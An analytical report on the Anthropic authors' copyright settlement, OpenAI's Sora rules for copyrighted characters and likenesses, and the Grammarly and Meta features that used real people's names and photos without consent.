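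The lawyers' motion gives the dates for Anthropic's payments, which Martínez-Olguín's order does not. Anthropic owed $300 million soon after preliminary approval and another $300 million soon after final approval. Two more payments of $450 million each were due by September 2026 and September 2027, or earlier if the company completed certain kinds of fundraising. It had completed one such fundraising round by March 2026, so the third payment became due within 30 days of final approval.

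The last payment was due by 2027 at the latest, though some reports gave 2027 as the payment date. Entangled Text's *Anthropic's $81.3 billion IPO makes the last $450 million owed to authors* (2026) explains that the company's stock market listing in November brought the deadline forward. Faisal puts the new deadline at about 19 December.

The authors' lawyers first asked for 20% of the fund and later for 12.5%, or $187.5 million. Martínez-Olguín thought this would be a windfall and awarded them $101.6 million, or about 6.8%. She reached that figure by multiplying the value of their time, about $27.1 million, by 3.75 to reflect the result and the risk they took. She also approved $2.6 million in expenses, an $18.2 million reserve for administration, and $15,000 for each of the three lead plaintiffs, who had each asked for $50,000.

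### One author's share

The novelist Courtney Milan subtracted these costs from the fund and divided the rest by the 440,490 books that owners had claimed. Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update*, a post on a blog that warns writers about bad deals and scams, reproduces the calculation. For a novel whose author and publisher split the money equally, the calculation works out as follows.

| | Amount per book |
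|---|---|
| Share of the $1.5 billion | $3,405 |
| Lawyers' fees | −$231 |
| Expenses, reserve and awards to lead plaintiffs | −$47 |
| Left for the owners | $3,127 |
| Author's half | $1,564 |

The first payment was $2,203.56 per book, or $1,101.78 for this author. This was about 70% of the total because Anthropic's first three payments came to $1.05 billion, 70% of the fund. The author can expect roughly $460 more after the last payment, depending on interest and how much of the reserve the administrators spend.

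By default, the author and publisher split the payment for a non-educational book equally, though claimants can propose a different split. Authors who published their own books, or whose rights have returned to them, keep the whole payment. For educational books, the split follows the contract. If the claimants disagree, a court-appointed lawyer decides, and there is no appeal. According to the Anthropic Copyright Settlement Website, payments for disputed books will come in a later round.

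Publishers share the money because many contracts give them the right to reproduce a book. Publishers Weekly's *Opening shots* (2025) reports that Alsup had stressed that the class included "everyone who owns the specific copyright interest in play". The equal split matches a common contract term for money recovered in copyright suits and gives authors a larger share than they usually get from sales.

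Many authors resented it anyway. Bloomsbury has 14,087 books on the list and stands to receive about $21 million. One writer complained to Victoria Strauss of Writer Beware that a publisher had excluded three of her books from the settlement by failing to register them, yet would still take half the money for the two it had registered. By contrast, Wizards of the Coast, which owns about 400 of the listed *Dungeons & Dragons* books outright, said it was passing on about $1.2 million to their writers, according to Faisal.

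### Claims and opt-outs

By 16 April 2026, owners had claimed 91.3% of the listed books. Martínez-Olguín called the class's response "overwhelmingly favorable" and cited a judge in another case who had described a rate of 86% as far above average. Only 350 owners had validly opted out by the deadline, which removed 1,802 books from the settlement. The authors' lawyers pointed out that other firms had spent heavily to persuade people to opt out, so owners had heard the arguments for doing so.

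The 91.3% figure is the share of books claimed, but Anthropic's deputy general counsel, Aparna Sridhar, described it as a share of rights holders. She said that "more than 91% of authors and publishers covered by the settlement" had claimed their share, according to Fortune's *Anthropic to pay authors $1.5 billion over pirated books used to train* (2026). A book counted as claimed if its publisher filed, even if its author never did, so the share of authors who filed could be much lower. An owner who didn't file can still be paid if another claimant identifies them.

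The claims are also weak evidence of trust. Owners who missed the opt-out deadline gave up the right to sue over the downloads whether or not they filed a claim, so they lost only time by filing. Opting out meant finding a lawyer and suing a wealthy company, with no guarantee of winning anything.

A class action is also an opt-out arrangement, and it shares some of the faults of the artists' registries. Owners of about 40,000 listed books had neither filed a claim nor opted out by April, and they gave up their right to sue over the downloads without payment. But the court required much better notice than any AI company had given. The administrator sent letters or emails to nearly 595,000 potential owners, and for 99.5% of the books, at least one message did not bounce.

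Even so, the notice did not reach some people. The Mexican novelist Laura Esquivel heard about the settlement from a friend the day after the deadline for opting out. She said the notice was not available in Spanish, and she then had a stroke before she could send her form. Martínez-Olguín accepted late requests from her and her nephew and co-author, Jordi Castells, but refused the others.

### Objections and appeals

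The court received 54 objections and comments, a few of them supportive. Many objectors thought $3,000 was too little when the law allowed up to $150,000. Martínez-Olguín replied that they had not considered the risk of losing, and that the payment was four times the usual minimum. The comparison with the minimum is fair for an author who would otherwise have received nothing, but it doesn't show what a jury would have awarded for deliberate piracy on this scale.

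Others objected that the list left out unregistered books, which Anthropic might also have downloaded. Martínez-Olguín answered that their owners had lost nothing, because they could still sue. But their claims are worth much less, because American law generally denies fixed damages to owners who registered too late. They would have to prove what the download cost them, which might be no more than the price of a copy. They may also have run out of time to sue. Law360's *Anthropic Says Authors' New AI Copyright Claims Fall Flat* reports that Anthropic has argued that a three-year limit bars new claims by authors who opted out.

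Three appeals followed final approval. Two came from law firms that the judge had excluded from the fees, and concern how the lawyers are paid. The third came from a class member who objected to the fees, the size of the payments and the exclusion of unregistered books. She filed her appeal on 31 August, 12 days after the deadline.

According to PayAuthors' *Bartz v. Anthropic settlement* (2026), the two sides agreed in September that the settlement had taken effect, assuming no late appeal would go ahead. They first expected to pay authors by 15 November, then moved the date to the week of 23 November. The appeals did not stop the first payments, which Faisal reports were arriving that week. Milan was among those who confirmed their arrival.

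The settlement process frustrated some authors. In *Anthropic Settlement* (Powers, 2026), a claimant describes a message that emphasized how to dispute a payment so heavily that people who agreed with the payment might think they had to respond, when they didn't need to do anything.

### What the settlement left alone

Anthropic must destroy the files it downloaded from the two libraries and any copies made from them, and certify in writing that it has done so. The commitment is binding because the court kept the power to enforce it. The deadline is 30 days after final judgment, or whenever Anthropic's legal duties to preserve the files end. Authors who opted out are suing over the same downloads, so the company may have to keep the files as evidence for years.

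One objector asked the court to order Anthropic to delete its models as well as the files, but Martínez-Olguín ruled that this went beyond the settlement. She also cited Anthropic's assurance that no part of either pirated collection was in the training data of any language model it had released commercially.

That assurance conflicts with much of the news coverage, which describes the payment as compensation for books used to train Claude. The assurance does not cover models that Anthropic trained but never sold. The authors' lawyers had agreed on a procedure for inspecting Anthropic's training data, so they had a better chance of checking it than artists had with Stability AI. If the assurance is accurate, deleting the released models would not undo the use of the pirated files. Claude may still have learned from the same books through scanned copies, which Alsup considered lawful.

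The settlement also does not license future training. Owners gave up claims over Anthropic's acquisition and copying of the listed books before 25 August 2025, but kept all claims about what its models produce and about anything the company does later. An author who has been paid could still sue if Claude reproduced a chapter of her listed novel for a user, or if Anthropic took her next book from a pirate library.

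If Anthropic bought and scanned another book, however, it could cite Alsup's ruling in its defense. Other judges are free to disagree with him, and the law remains unsettled. Meta won a similar case in 2025 because the authors suing it had not shown that training harmed the market for their books. The authors asked for permission to appeal in 2026, citing conflicting decisions, according to Law360's *Meta AI Order Offers Novel Question For 9th Circ., Authors Say*.

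Anthropic denied liability when it answered the lawsuit, and its statement on final approval contained no apology, although the company has apologized to AI researchers in a dispute over hidden limits in Claude Fable 5. Sridhar said that "training AI on books is fair use under copyright law" and that the company looked forward to closing the matter. Other authors were still suing, so its lawyers had a reason to avoid any admission. Authors who mainly wanted Anthropic to acknowledge that it should have asked their permission did not get that from the settlement.

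Graeber told NPR that he was proud that "a ragtag bunch of authors" had held together against Anthropic, but that two years of travel and lost work had left him poorer (*Authors have mixed feelings about the $1.5B Anthropic copyright infringement ruling*, 2026). In the same report, Bartz said the technology was being used to try to "put us out of a job". A payment for piracy does not address that fear, because a model trained on purchased books could compete with her just as well.

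### Whether $1.5 billion deters piracy

The Authors Guild, which represents writers in the United States, praised the settlement. It wrote in *Court Grants Final Approval of $1.5 Billion Anthropic Copyright Settlement* that pirating books on an industrial scale now "carries a hefty price tag". But Thomas Heldrup of the Danish Rights Alliance, an anti-piracy group, told the Associated Press that AI companies see such settlements "as a price of conducting business in a fiercely competitive space".

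The $1.5 billion settlement comes to about $214 for each of the seven million downloads, several times the price of most new books, so piracy cost Anthropic more than buying the books would have. But a company racing its competitors may care more about getting the books quickly, and Anthropic's value had grown enormously by the time it had to pay. The settlement was less than 1% of what the company said it was worth in September 2025. The settlement gives other developers a good reason to buy their books, but much less reason to ask authors for permission.

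### Licences and new lawsuits

When the parties announced the settlement, the Guild's chief executive, Mary Rasenberger, said she expected it to "lead to more licensing" that would give authors both payment and control, according to Michigan Public (2025). In July 2026 the Guild's policy director, Umair Kazi, was still arguing for licensing, telling NPR that authors could use a licence to restrict how their work appears in a chatbot's answers, for example by permitting training only.

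Alsup's ruling weakens authors' position in negotiations over licences. If a developer can lawfully train on a book after buying one copy, it has little reason to pay extra for a licence. It might still do so to protect itself in case a higher court disagrees, to get clean digital files, or to offer users passages that fair use would not cover. Licences signed by authors who had objected to the piracy would be a clearer sign of renewed cooperation than settlement claims.

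Authors disagree about what they want from such a deal. Two objectors asked the court for a licensing scheme, which suggests that they would accept training if developers paid for it. Another wanted to end training on scanned books altogether. A commenter on Writer Beware wrote that a relative who is a scholar was happy for Claude to draw on their books and glad to be compensated for the piracy. eWeek's *Anthropic and Authors Settle Landmark AI Copyright Case* reports that groups that filed a brief during the case had warned that three plaintiffs could not speak for everyone because opinions about AI training varied so widely.

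About 100 authors and publishers who opted out of the settlement, including Esquivel and Castells, have brought their own suits. In one of these suits, the two sides have agreed to private mediation by 14 June 2027, according to PayAuthors' *Joint filing* (2026). In late November 2026, as the first payments reached the authors who had settled, another group sued Anthropic and five other AI companies over the same pirate libraries.

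## OpenAI's change to copyright and likeness rules in Sora

Studios and performers who objected to Sora, OpenAI's video generator, complained mainly about the videos it produced, whereas authors sued Anthropic over the copies of books it had collected. A Sora user could type a sentence to put SpongeBob or a dead singer into a short video, then share it with strangers. Three days after the app launched, OpenAI promised to change its rule on characters. It closed the app less than seven months later.

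### Two rules at launch

On 30 September 2025 OpenAI released a new model, Sora 2, and an invitation-only app for it in the United States and Canada. The app showed an endless feed of ten-second videos, with sound, that users had generated. AP's *OpenAI pulls the plug on Sora* (2026) describes the app as an attempt to win some of the attention, and perhaps the advertising money, that short videos bring to TikTok and YouTube.

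For living people, the rule was opt-in. Someone who wanted to appear in videos verified their identity and gave the app their face and voice, which it stored as a "cameo". According to OpenAI's *Launching Sora responsibly* (2025), people who made a cameo chose who could use it, could withdraw it at any time, and could see and delete every video that included it. OpenAI said it also took measures to block depictions of public figures who had not made one.

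Sora could use fictional characters unless their owners opted out. The day before the launch, Babu reported for Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, that OpenAI had spent the past week telling studios and talent agencies about the process. Barkin explains in *OpenAI's "Sora" Sparks Copyright and Fair Use Debate* that owners couldn't withdraw everything at once and had to ask OpenAI to block particular characters or flag particular videos. A studio that wanted to block hundreds of characters would therefore have to list each one.

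Requiring consent is more practical for faces than for copyrighted characters. A person can consent to the use of their own face in a few minutes, while several companies may share the rights to a cartoon character, and a developer would have to find them all. But OpenAI could have blocked characters until an owner came forward. When it previewed the first version of Sora in 2024, it said it would restrict prompts for existing intellectual property, so its later opt-out rule for characters relaxed that policy.

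### Altman's post of 3 October

Cartoon Brew reported that Sora's feed soon filled with characters from *South Park*, *Dragon Ball Z*, *Rick and Morty* and *SpongeBob SquarePants*, and that agencies and studios warned their clients to opt out. According to Awesome Capital's *OpenAI's Sora Poses Risk to Creators* (2025), the agency WME told OpenAI that it was opting out all its clients, even if the owners of works associated with them had not opted out. Actors usually don't own the characters they play, so a studio's choice might not match theirs.

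Late on Friday 3 October, Altman promised in *Sora update #1* to give owners more control over their characters, "similar to the opt-in model for likeness but with additional controls". They would be able to specify how Sora could use a character, "including not at all". He also said OpenAI would try sharing revenue with owners who wanted users to generate their characters, and planned to start "very soon". He warned that some unauthorized videos would still get through.

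Several outlets misread Altman's post, including eWeek in *OpenAI Is Going To Let Copyright Holders Opt Out of Sora 2* and Tom's Guide in *OpenAI announces sweeping new copyright rule for Sora 2*. Both described the new rule as an opt-out, which copyright owners already had. Altman had compared it to the likeness rule, under which people do not appear unless they opt in. But he called the new rule only "similar to" that one, so the two could still differ. He gave no date for the change and did not say what would happen to characters whose owners never replied, or to videos that users had already made.

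Users' experiences over the next few days fit an opt-in rule better. Gizmodo's *You Can’t Use Copyrighted Characters in OpenAI’s Sora Anymore* describes social media full of people angry that they could no longer make clips of their favourite characters. Individual requests from owners could account for some of the blocks, but probably not for such a sudden and widely felt change. Creative Bloq's *Did OpenAI really not see the Sora 2 copyright controversy coming* reported that users quickly found ways around the blocks.

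Altman's blog post promising changes "soon" evidently did not reassure Hollywood, since much of the industry's public criticism came afterwards. On 6 October the Motion Picture Association, which lobbies for the big studios, said that preventing infringement was OpenAI's responsibility, not copyright owners'. Gizmodo presents this statement as a cause of OpenAI's reversal, but it came three days after Altman's post. The agency CAA then demanded control, permission and compensation for its clients. United Talent Agency went further and called unpaid use without consent "exploitation, not innovation", according to MPR News (2025).

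The reversal took these characters away from people who had joined the app to play with them. One wrote on Reddit that copyrighted material was "the only reason this app was so fun". These users had a weaker claim than GPT-4o's users, because the characters belonged to someone else and had been available to them for only a few days. However, some of their clips may have been lawful. Barkin notes that OpenAI might have a better defence for parodies. A filter that blocks every picture of SpongeBob also blocks parodies of him. If OpenAI had settled the rule with the characters' owners before the launch, users would at least have known what the app allowed.

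### Whether OpenAI expected the backlash

Altman presented the change as a lesson from experience. He wrote that OpenAI had discussed the question at length before the launch, but could "do more than just theorize" once people were using the app. *OpenAI wasn't expecting Sora's copyright drama* reports that he later said video "felt more different to images than people expected". OpenAI had some basis for comparing the two, because its image generator had also drawn criticism in March 2025, when it produced a flood of pictures in the style of the Japanese animation company Studio Ghibli. But the cases differed legally, since copyright protects characters such as SpongeBob but not an animation style.

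Edward Lee, a law professor at Santa Clara University, called OpenAI's switch from opt-out predictable in *After successful Sora PR, Sam Altman switches from opt out*, a post on his blog Chat GPT Is Eating the World. He accused the company of "highly orchestrated gaslighting" to get as much coverage as possible for its launches. OpenAI's general counsel, Che Chang, denied this in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Legal Chief Moves Nimbly When Copyright Backlash Hits* (2025), saying it was "absolutely not a press stunt" because OpenAI would have planned one differently. He also said the company had consulted rights owners before and after the release.

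OpenAI very likely expected owners to object. It was already defending several copyright lawsuits, and studios had recently sued the makers of other image and video generators. The consultation that Chang cites in OpenAI's defence is further evidence of this, because it gave studios and agencies a chance to comment on the opt-out rule before the launch.

Lee's accusation also requires that OpenAI had decided to retract the rule before announcing it, and nobody has published evidence of that. The app did rise to the top of Apple's App Store and reach a million downloads faster than ChatGPT had, according to Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026). But users could also make videos of themselves and their friends, so it is unclear how much of this success came from the characters. A planned retraction would also have been risky, because the original rule gave possible plaintiffs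 several days of videos to cite, and retracting it angered the users it had attracted.

More likely, OpenAI knew the rule might provoke owners, hoped enough of them would tolerate or even welcome it, and was prepared to back down if they didn't. For a few days, OpenAI benefited from an app full of famous characters, while owners had to find the videos and object. Internal documents could change this assessment if, for instance, they showed that OpenAI had an opt-in version ready before 30 September.

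### Performers and families of the dead

The opt-in rule for living people sometimes failed. Bryan Cranston, the star of *Breaking Bad*, found that users had generated videos with his face and voice during the invitation-only launch, and he alerted SAG-AFTRA. On 20 October the union, Cranston, OpenAI, United Talent Agency, CAA and the Association of Talent Agents issued a joint statement. In it, OpenAI "expressed regret for these unintentional generations" and agreed to work with the union and the agencies on stronger safeguards (SAG-AFTRA, 2025).

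TheWrap's *OpenAI Works With SAG-AFTRA, Agencies on Sora 2 Guardrails* reports that, according to the union, OpenAI apologized. Kim and colleagues define an apology as acknowledging both responsibility and regret, and the statement is less clear about responsibility. It stresses that OpenAI had required consent from the start and that the videos were unintentional, which describes a failure of competence rather than integrity. That description is believable in Cranston's case because the videos broke OpenAI's own published rule. OpenAI could not have described the opt-out for characters the same way, since it had chosen that policy.

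The joint statement gave performers allies who could check on OpenAI, but a law would protect performers better. MPR News reports that OpenAI, the union and the agencies also backed a federal bill similar to a California law that requires performers' consent for digital replicas. Such a law would also bind OpenAI's competitors, including any less willing to negotiate.

Sora's default rules protected dead people less than living people, and families had to find videos of their dead relatives and ask OpenAI to stop them. Users made videos of Michael Jackson, Martin Luther King Jr. and the children's television host Mister Rogers. AP reports that OpenAI cracked down only after an outcry from family estates and an actors' union. The families of Robin Williams and George Carlin were among those who objected. OpenAI blocked videos of King and let other estates opt out.

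Permission arguably should not be required for every historical figure. A teacher who wants a video of Napoleon should not have to look for his heirs, and satire of dead politicians has value. But OpenAI could have required consent for people who died within, say, the last 50 years, which would have covered Williams and Carlin but not Napoleon.

Some celebrities were happy to take part. The boxer and influencer Jake Paul opened his cameo to the public, and videos of him drew more than a billion views in six days, according to the law review article *Forgiveness Before Permission*. Paul was an investor in OpenAI, so he had more to gain than most performers, but his case shows that an app can ask permission first and still feature famous people.

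OpenAI later loosened the likeness rule. At launch, users couldn't upload pictures from their phones. By March 2026, under OpenAI's *Creating with Sora safely* (2026), they could make videos from photos of real people. They had to declare that those people had agreed, and OpenAI relied on their word. It applied stricter filters to these videos than to cameos, particularly when the photo showed a child. A person with a cameo could review every video that included it, but the rules described no such power for a person in an uploaded photo. OpenAI dated these rules 23 March, one day before it announced the end of Sora.

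### Filtering videos without changing the training data

In his post, Altman addressed what users could generate but did not mention training. Sora could draw SpongeBob because OpenAI had trained it on videos that showed him, and a new rule about prompts could not remove that ability.

If a user asks for SpongeBob in a boxing match, a filter can reject the prompt because it contains his name. If the user asks instead for a square yellow sponge in brown trousers, the prompt may pass, and a second filter has to recognize him in the finished video. OpenAI used both kinds of filter against sexual and violent material. When both fail, the user gets the video, because the model can still draw the character. A copyright owner who wants more certainty needs OpenAI to train a new model without that character, which costs far more than adding a filter.

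Gizmodo pointed out that copyright owners had gained some control over the model's output but seemed to have had little over its training. It cited a Washington Post report that the first Sora had been trained on copyrighted videos without permission, and argued that Sora 2's accurate imitations suggested it had been trained the same way.

Barkin explains that the two uses also raise different legal questions. One is whether a developer may train on a work without permission, and the other is whether a generated video is an unlawful adaptation of the work. OpenAI relies on fair use for training and can argue that a model serves a different purpose from the cartoons it was trained on. That argument is harder to make about a generated cartoon, which entertains people as the original does and might replace it. In a 2023 case about Andy Warhol's portraits of the musician Prince, the US Supreme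 Court made fair use harder to claim for a commercial work that shares the original's purpose.

This difference probably made the concession easier for OpenAI. Blocking characters reduced its risk where its legal position was weaker, without requiring it to admit that it needed permission for training. Some owners wanted more. Altman had praised Japan's "remarkable creative output" in his post, but later that month a Japanese trade association that includes Studio Ghibli and the game company Square Enix demanded that OpenAI stop using its members' work.

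### The Disney licence

The clearest sign of renewed cooperation came from Disney, which, according to eWeek, had opted out of Sora. On 11 December 2025 Disney announced a three-year agreement that would let Sora's users make videos with more than 200 of its characters, including Mickey Mouse, Darth Vader and Iron Man. The licence covered animated, masked and creature characters but no actors' faces or voices. Disney also planned to stream selected videos on Disney+ and use OpenAI's models in its own business.

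Disney agreed to invest $1 billion in OpenAI and would receive warrants, which are rights to buy more shares later. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Discontinues Support for Sora, Winds Down Disney Deal* (2026) reports that the deal was entirely in warrants, so the licence did not bring Disney a cash fee. Disney's reward therefore depended on OpenAI's future value. This made Disney vulnerable to OpenAI in the sense that Mayer and colleagues use to define trust, although it would have had a contract to protect it.

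The agreement also treated outputs and training separately. Disney said in its announcement that the companies would respect owners' rights "in relation to the outputs of models". The deal prohibited OpenAI from training on Disney's content, according to the radio station 92.9 The Wave. Under those terms, Sora would have had to draw Mickey Mouse from what it had already learned or from reference pictures that Disney supplied.

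At the time, Roytburg (2025), in *OpenAI and Disney just ended the 'war' between AI and Hollywood*, reported the deal as a peace settlement for the whole industry. This overstated its reach, because Disney could not settle on behalf of other studios. The new rule may have helped bring about the deal, since a licence is worth little if users can have the characters for free. But Disney had already opted out and could have negotiated from that position, so the deal does not show that the reversal persuaded Disney.

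Disney and OpenAI never completed the deal, which was still subject to final contracts and board approval when it was announced in December. On 24 March 2026 OpenAI said it would discontinue Sora, and a source told Axios that no money had changed hands with Disney. 404 Media's *Disney's OpenAI Sora Disaster Shows AI Will Not Save Hollywood* reports that users never got to make anything with Disney's characters.

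### The end of the app

OpenAI closed the app on 26 April 2026 and the API on 24 September to concentrate its staff and scarce computing power on other products. Axios reported that downloads had also fallen 45% by January. Some users may have left because they missed the characters, but many people lose interest in a new app after a week, and the figure doesn't show how much of the decline was due to each.

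Disney said that it respected OpenAI's decision to close Sora, had appreciated the collaboration and would keep working with AI platforms. The closure was not a break between the two companies over rights. 毕 (2026) reported in *Sora关门、TikTok开门，迪士尼IP授权“换轨”* that Disney agreed in August to let TikTok's users draw on hundreds of films from Pixar, Marvel and its other brands.

There is no public record that OpenAI ever shared Sora's revenue with the owners of characters, although Altman promised to start "very soon" almost six months before the announcement that the app would close. The promise was doubtful from the beginning, because Altman wrote in the same post that OpenAI still had to "somehow make money" from video.

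Closing Sora stopped people from making new videos in the app but did nothing about existing ones, so it was an incomplete remedy for, say, a family distressed by a fake video of a dead parent. Tools for removing Sora's watermark had spread within about a week of the launch, so anyone who had saved a clip could pass it off as real. Field (2026), in *OpenAI shuts down Sora video generator*, reported criticism from civil society groups that people harmed by the videos still had no redress.

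Sora may also return under another owner. In October 2026, The Information's *OpenAI's Plan To Revive Sora* reported that OpenAI was considering reviving the model. OpenAI was in talks with a startup that makes AI video tools for filmmakers, founded by former Hollywood executive Jeffrey Katzenberg, former Sora research head Bill Peebles and former Dropbox finance chief Sujay Jaswa. The startup would adapt Sora and sell it as software or a service, and OpenAI would receive shares, according to 智东西's *OpenAI弃子变棋子，Sora借初创公司复活* (2026). They had not settled whether the startup would get the model's weights. Altman made his promise about characters on behalf of OpenAI, so it would bind the startup only if the contract required it.

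### Who could negotiate

Studios and large agencies heard about the opt-out rule before the launch, but Barkin warned that smaller creators might never hear of it. To opt out, an independent cartoonist would have had to learn about an invitation-only app, find out whether it could generate her characters, and send OpenAI a request for each character.

In principle, an opt-in rule helps the cartoonist more than it helps Disney, because it protects her without any work on her part. But OpenAI has to recognize her characters to enforce it. Its staff know what SpongeBob looks like but have probably never seen the fox in a webcomic with 3,000 readers. Media Manager, a tool OpenAI promised in 2024 and never released, might have let her register the fox. The risk is lower because the model is less likely to have learned an obscure character well, but a user could still describe the fox in detail.

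The new rule formally applied "the same standard towards everyone", as Altman had promised, but some groups had more leverage than others. SAG-AFTRA's members had a union that could get OpenAI to sign a joint statement within weeks, and Disney could offer characters that millions of people wanted. A freelance illustrator had neither advantage, and if strangers were copying her style rather than her characters, she could not use copyright to opt out because it does not protect style.

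Even the people who made Disney's characters had little say in the deal, because Disney owns the rights. The Writers Guild of America called the deal a theft of its members' work.

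## Features that used people's names and photos at Grammarly and Meta

OpenAI's Sora required living people to agree before users put them in videos. In 2026, writers and Instagram users discovered two features that didn't require consent. Grammarly, a writing assistant, put the names of real authors and journalists on advice written by AI, and Meta's image generator let people make pictures from strangers' Instagram photos. Both companies withdrew the features soon after people objected.

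### How Expert Review worked

Grammarly's owner, Superhuman, launched Expert Review in August 2025 for customers who paid $12 a month. *Class Action Complaint*, by the investigative journalist Julia Angwin (2026), describes how the feature worked. Grammarly read the customer's draft, picked several experts and displayed a message such as "Applying ideas from Julia Angwin". Comments under an expert's name then appeared beside particular passages. Clicking a comment opened a longer suggestion "inspired" by that expert, and a button pasted sample text into the draft.

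In *Grammarly turned me into an AI editor against my will*, Casey Newton describes trying the feature on a colleague's article about a protest. Under the name of John Carreyrou, the reporter who exposed the blood-testing company Theranos, it recommended opening with sensory details such as "chalk dust in the air". Newton found the advice bland. In *Why I'm suing Grammarly*, Angwin (2026) describes worse advice given under her own name. Grammarly suggested opening a news article about hospital websites with an invented patient called Laura, so a reporter who accepted the suggestion would have published a fabrication.

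Superhuman's chief executive, Shishir Mehrotra, said in The Verge's *Confronting the CEO of the AI company that impersonated me* that Grammarly asked language models which people would be most useful for a given draft, then had the models write suggestions based on those people's best-known work. The models chose Stephen King, the astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson, and dead authors such as Carl Sagan and bell hooks. Angwin estimates in her complaint that the models named at least hundreds of people.

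Customers couldn't request a particular expert, so a writer had no reliable way to check whether Grammarly was using her name. Reporters at The Verge had found Newton among the experts, but he couldn't get the feature to show his name.

### From an opt-out to an apology

Newton published his article on 9 March 2026. Superhuman told him that experts could now opt out by email, and that it wanted them to have "greater control over whether their name is used". This offer was of little use to people who had never heard of the feature, and Engadget's *Grammarly has disabled its tool offering generative-AI feedback credited to real writers* pointed out that it was of no use to experts who had died.

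The journalist Kara Swisher, whose name had appeared on advice in Newton's test, called the company "rapacious information and identity thieves". John Kaag, a philosopher at the University of Massachusetts Lowell, argued in Times Higher Education's *Grammarly faces lawsuit over AI tool using academics’ identities* (2026) that the names implied an endorsement scholars had never given. Kaag had helped another company, Rebind, make a chatbot about Thoreau's *Walden*, under a contract and using about 30 hours of his recorded commentary. He therefore had an interest in the comparison, but it shows that such a product can be built with consent. Recording hundreds of experts for 30 hours each would be slow and expensive, so a company might prefer not to ask.

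On 11 March, Mehrotra announced on LinkedIn that Superhuman would disable Expert Review and redesign it. Angwin sued the same day. In the interview with The Verge, editor-in-chief Nilay Patel, whose name Grammarly had also used, said the company had withdrawn the feature only after the lawsuit. Mehrotra replied that the announcement came "well before" it. Times Higher Education also reported that the announcement came first, but on the same day. The filing therefore didn't cause the withdrawal, though Superhuman may have known that a lawsuit was likely.

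In his post, Mehrotra wrote "we fell short on this" and "I want to apologize", which on its face meets Kim and colleagues' definition of an apology. Josh Bernoff, in *The inadequacy of Grammarly's apology*, objected that the post never named what the company had done wrong. Mehrotra mentioned experts' concern that the feature had "misrepresented their voices", a complaint about accuracy, but did not say that Superhuman should have asked the experts first.

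In the interview, Mehrotra apologized again, saying that the company had "under-delivered" for experts. He repeatedly called Expert Review a bad feature but denied that it had impersonated anyone. The apology was probably sincere about the quality of the product, but it didn't address the objection of writers who would have refused permission even if the advice had been excellent.

### Angwin's lawsuit

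Angwin sued under the right of publicity, which lets people control the commercial use of their identity. *Grammarly Suit Flags Right Of Publicity As Key AI Issue* (Schneider, 2026) contrasts it with copyright, which concerns the copying of creative work. Angwin therefore doesn't have to show that Grammarly copied any of her writing. New York requires written consent before a company uses a living person's name "for advertising purposes, or for the purposes of trade", and California has a similar law.

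Angwin wants to represent everyone in the United States whose name Expert Review used without consent. In her complaint, she asks for damages, the profits Superhuman made from the names, and a court order against further violations. Law360's *Angwin v. Superhuman Platform, Inc* (2026) lists the case before Judge John G. Koeltl in New York. There is no public report of a ruling, a settlement, or a decision on whether she may represent the others.

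Superhuman says the claims are without merit. Mehrotra argues that Grammarly merely credited its sources, linking to the work behind each suggestion and notifying users that the experts had no relationship with the company. He warned that if crediting people counted as using their identity, nobody could discuss anyone else's work. His concern is fair, because a critic who writes "Stephen King would cut this paragraph" shouldn't need King's consent, even if the critic is wrong about what King would do.

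But the critic offers that opinion as their own, whereas Grammarly put King's name at the top of the comment. Patel said he had never given advice like the suggestion under his name, so there was nothing to attribute to him. Mehrotra himself conceded that software can't work out how someone edits from their published writing. That concession explains why the advice was poor, but it also weakens the claim that the advice came from the experts' work. (The two sides also disagree about the notices. Mehrotra says they appeared at the top and bottom of the panel, while Newton found a disclaimer a few hundred words down a support page.)

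Newton raised a harder problem for the critics by pointing out that anyone can ask a chatbot to edit a draft as he would, and he won't be paid. He still thought Grammarly's conduct was worse, because the company sold a feature built around real people's names. Newton, whose fiancé works at Anthropic, admitted that the distinction was narrower than he would like. The most important difference may be that chatbot users choose the name themselves and know Newton isn't involved, while Grammarly presented his name to customers as part of a product.

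### Meta's three days

The tagging feature in Muse Image, which Meta released on 7 July 2026, covered every adult's public Instagram account unless the owner opted out. *Amid criticism, Meta reins in new AI tool* (Veiga, 2026) describes a flurry of posts warning Instagram users about the feature and telling them how to change the setting. SAG-AFTRA gave its members the same advice. Instagram users were better placed to opt out than the experts whose names Grammarly used, because they at least knew they had a public account.

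Meta removed the tagging feature on 10 July. It told the press that it had intended "to provide a useful creative tool and to give people control" over the use of their public content, but had "heard the feedback that this feature missed the mark", so the feature was "no longer available". Neither this statement nor the update to the launch announcement contained an apology, and in the statement Meta presented the fault as something users had reported rather than its own conclusion. Meta also described the control generously, since it was a setting that many people discovered only through the protest.

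SAG-AFTRA nevertheless praised the withdrawal as "the right thing to do", but said it had been unwise to encourage people to make digital replicas without consent. In its statement, the union did not ask for payment or for a promise about future products. Meta had withdrawn the feature before there was anything to negotiate, unlike OpenAI in the dispute over Sora.

Meta removed its feature much sooner after launch than Superhuman, whose Expert Review ran for about seven months. Most of that difference comes from when people noticed. Meta had announced its feature to the public, whereas Mehrotra described Expert Review as "fairly buried". Newton learned on Friday 6 March that Grammarly was using his name, and Expert Review was gone by the following Wednesday. Superhuman took only a few days longer than Meta once writers began to complain in public, and it spent some of those days trying an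 opt-out.

### Payment, advice and pictures

Neither company offered to pay people for what it had already done. Patel asked Mehrotra several times what Superhuman should pay for using his name. Mehrotra answered that experts who built their own AI agents for the company's platform could earn money under a 70/30 revenue split. That would pay them for new work but not for the earlier use of their names.

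A fair sum would be difficult to calculate. Angwin alleges in her complaint that Superhuman earned millions of dollars from subscriptions that included Expert Review, but they also covered about a dozen other tools. Mehrotra said that hardly anyone used the feature and that most experts' names had appeared only a few times. If so, each expert's share of the revenue would be small. However, New York law also allows extra damages when a company knowingly uses a name without consent.

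Superhuman has records that could be used to check his claim. Mehrotra said the company had logged customers' interactions with Expert Review but had not labelled them by expert, and that he expected to have to produce the logs for the lawsuit. Until then, people can't find out whether Grammarly used their name or what it attributed to them. Superhuman could have searched the logs for each expert's name and notified the experts it found, without waiting for a court.

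Mehrotra had run the product team at YouTube, where his staff built Content ID, a system that finds copies of a creator's videos and lets the creator collect the money those copies earn. He cited it as an example of doing more than the law requires. A similarly generous remedy for Expert Review would have been to tell writers how often their names had appeared and offer them a share of the proceeds.

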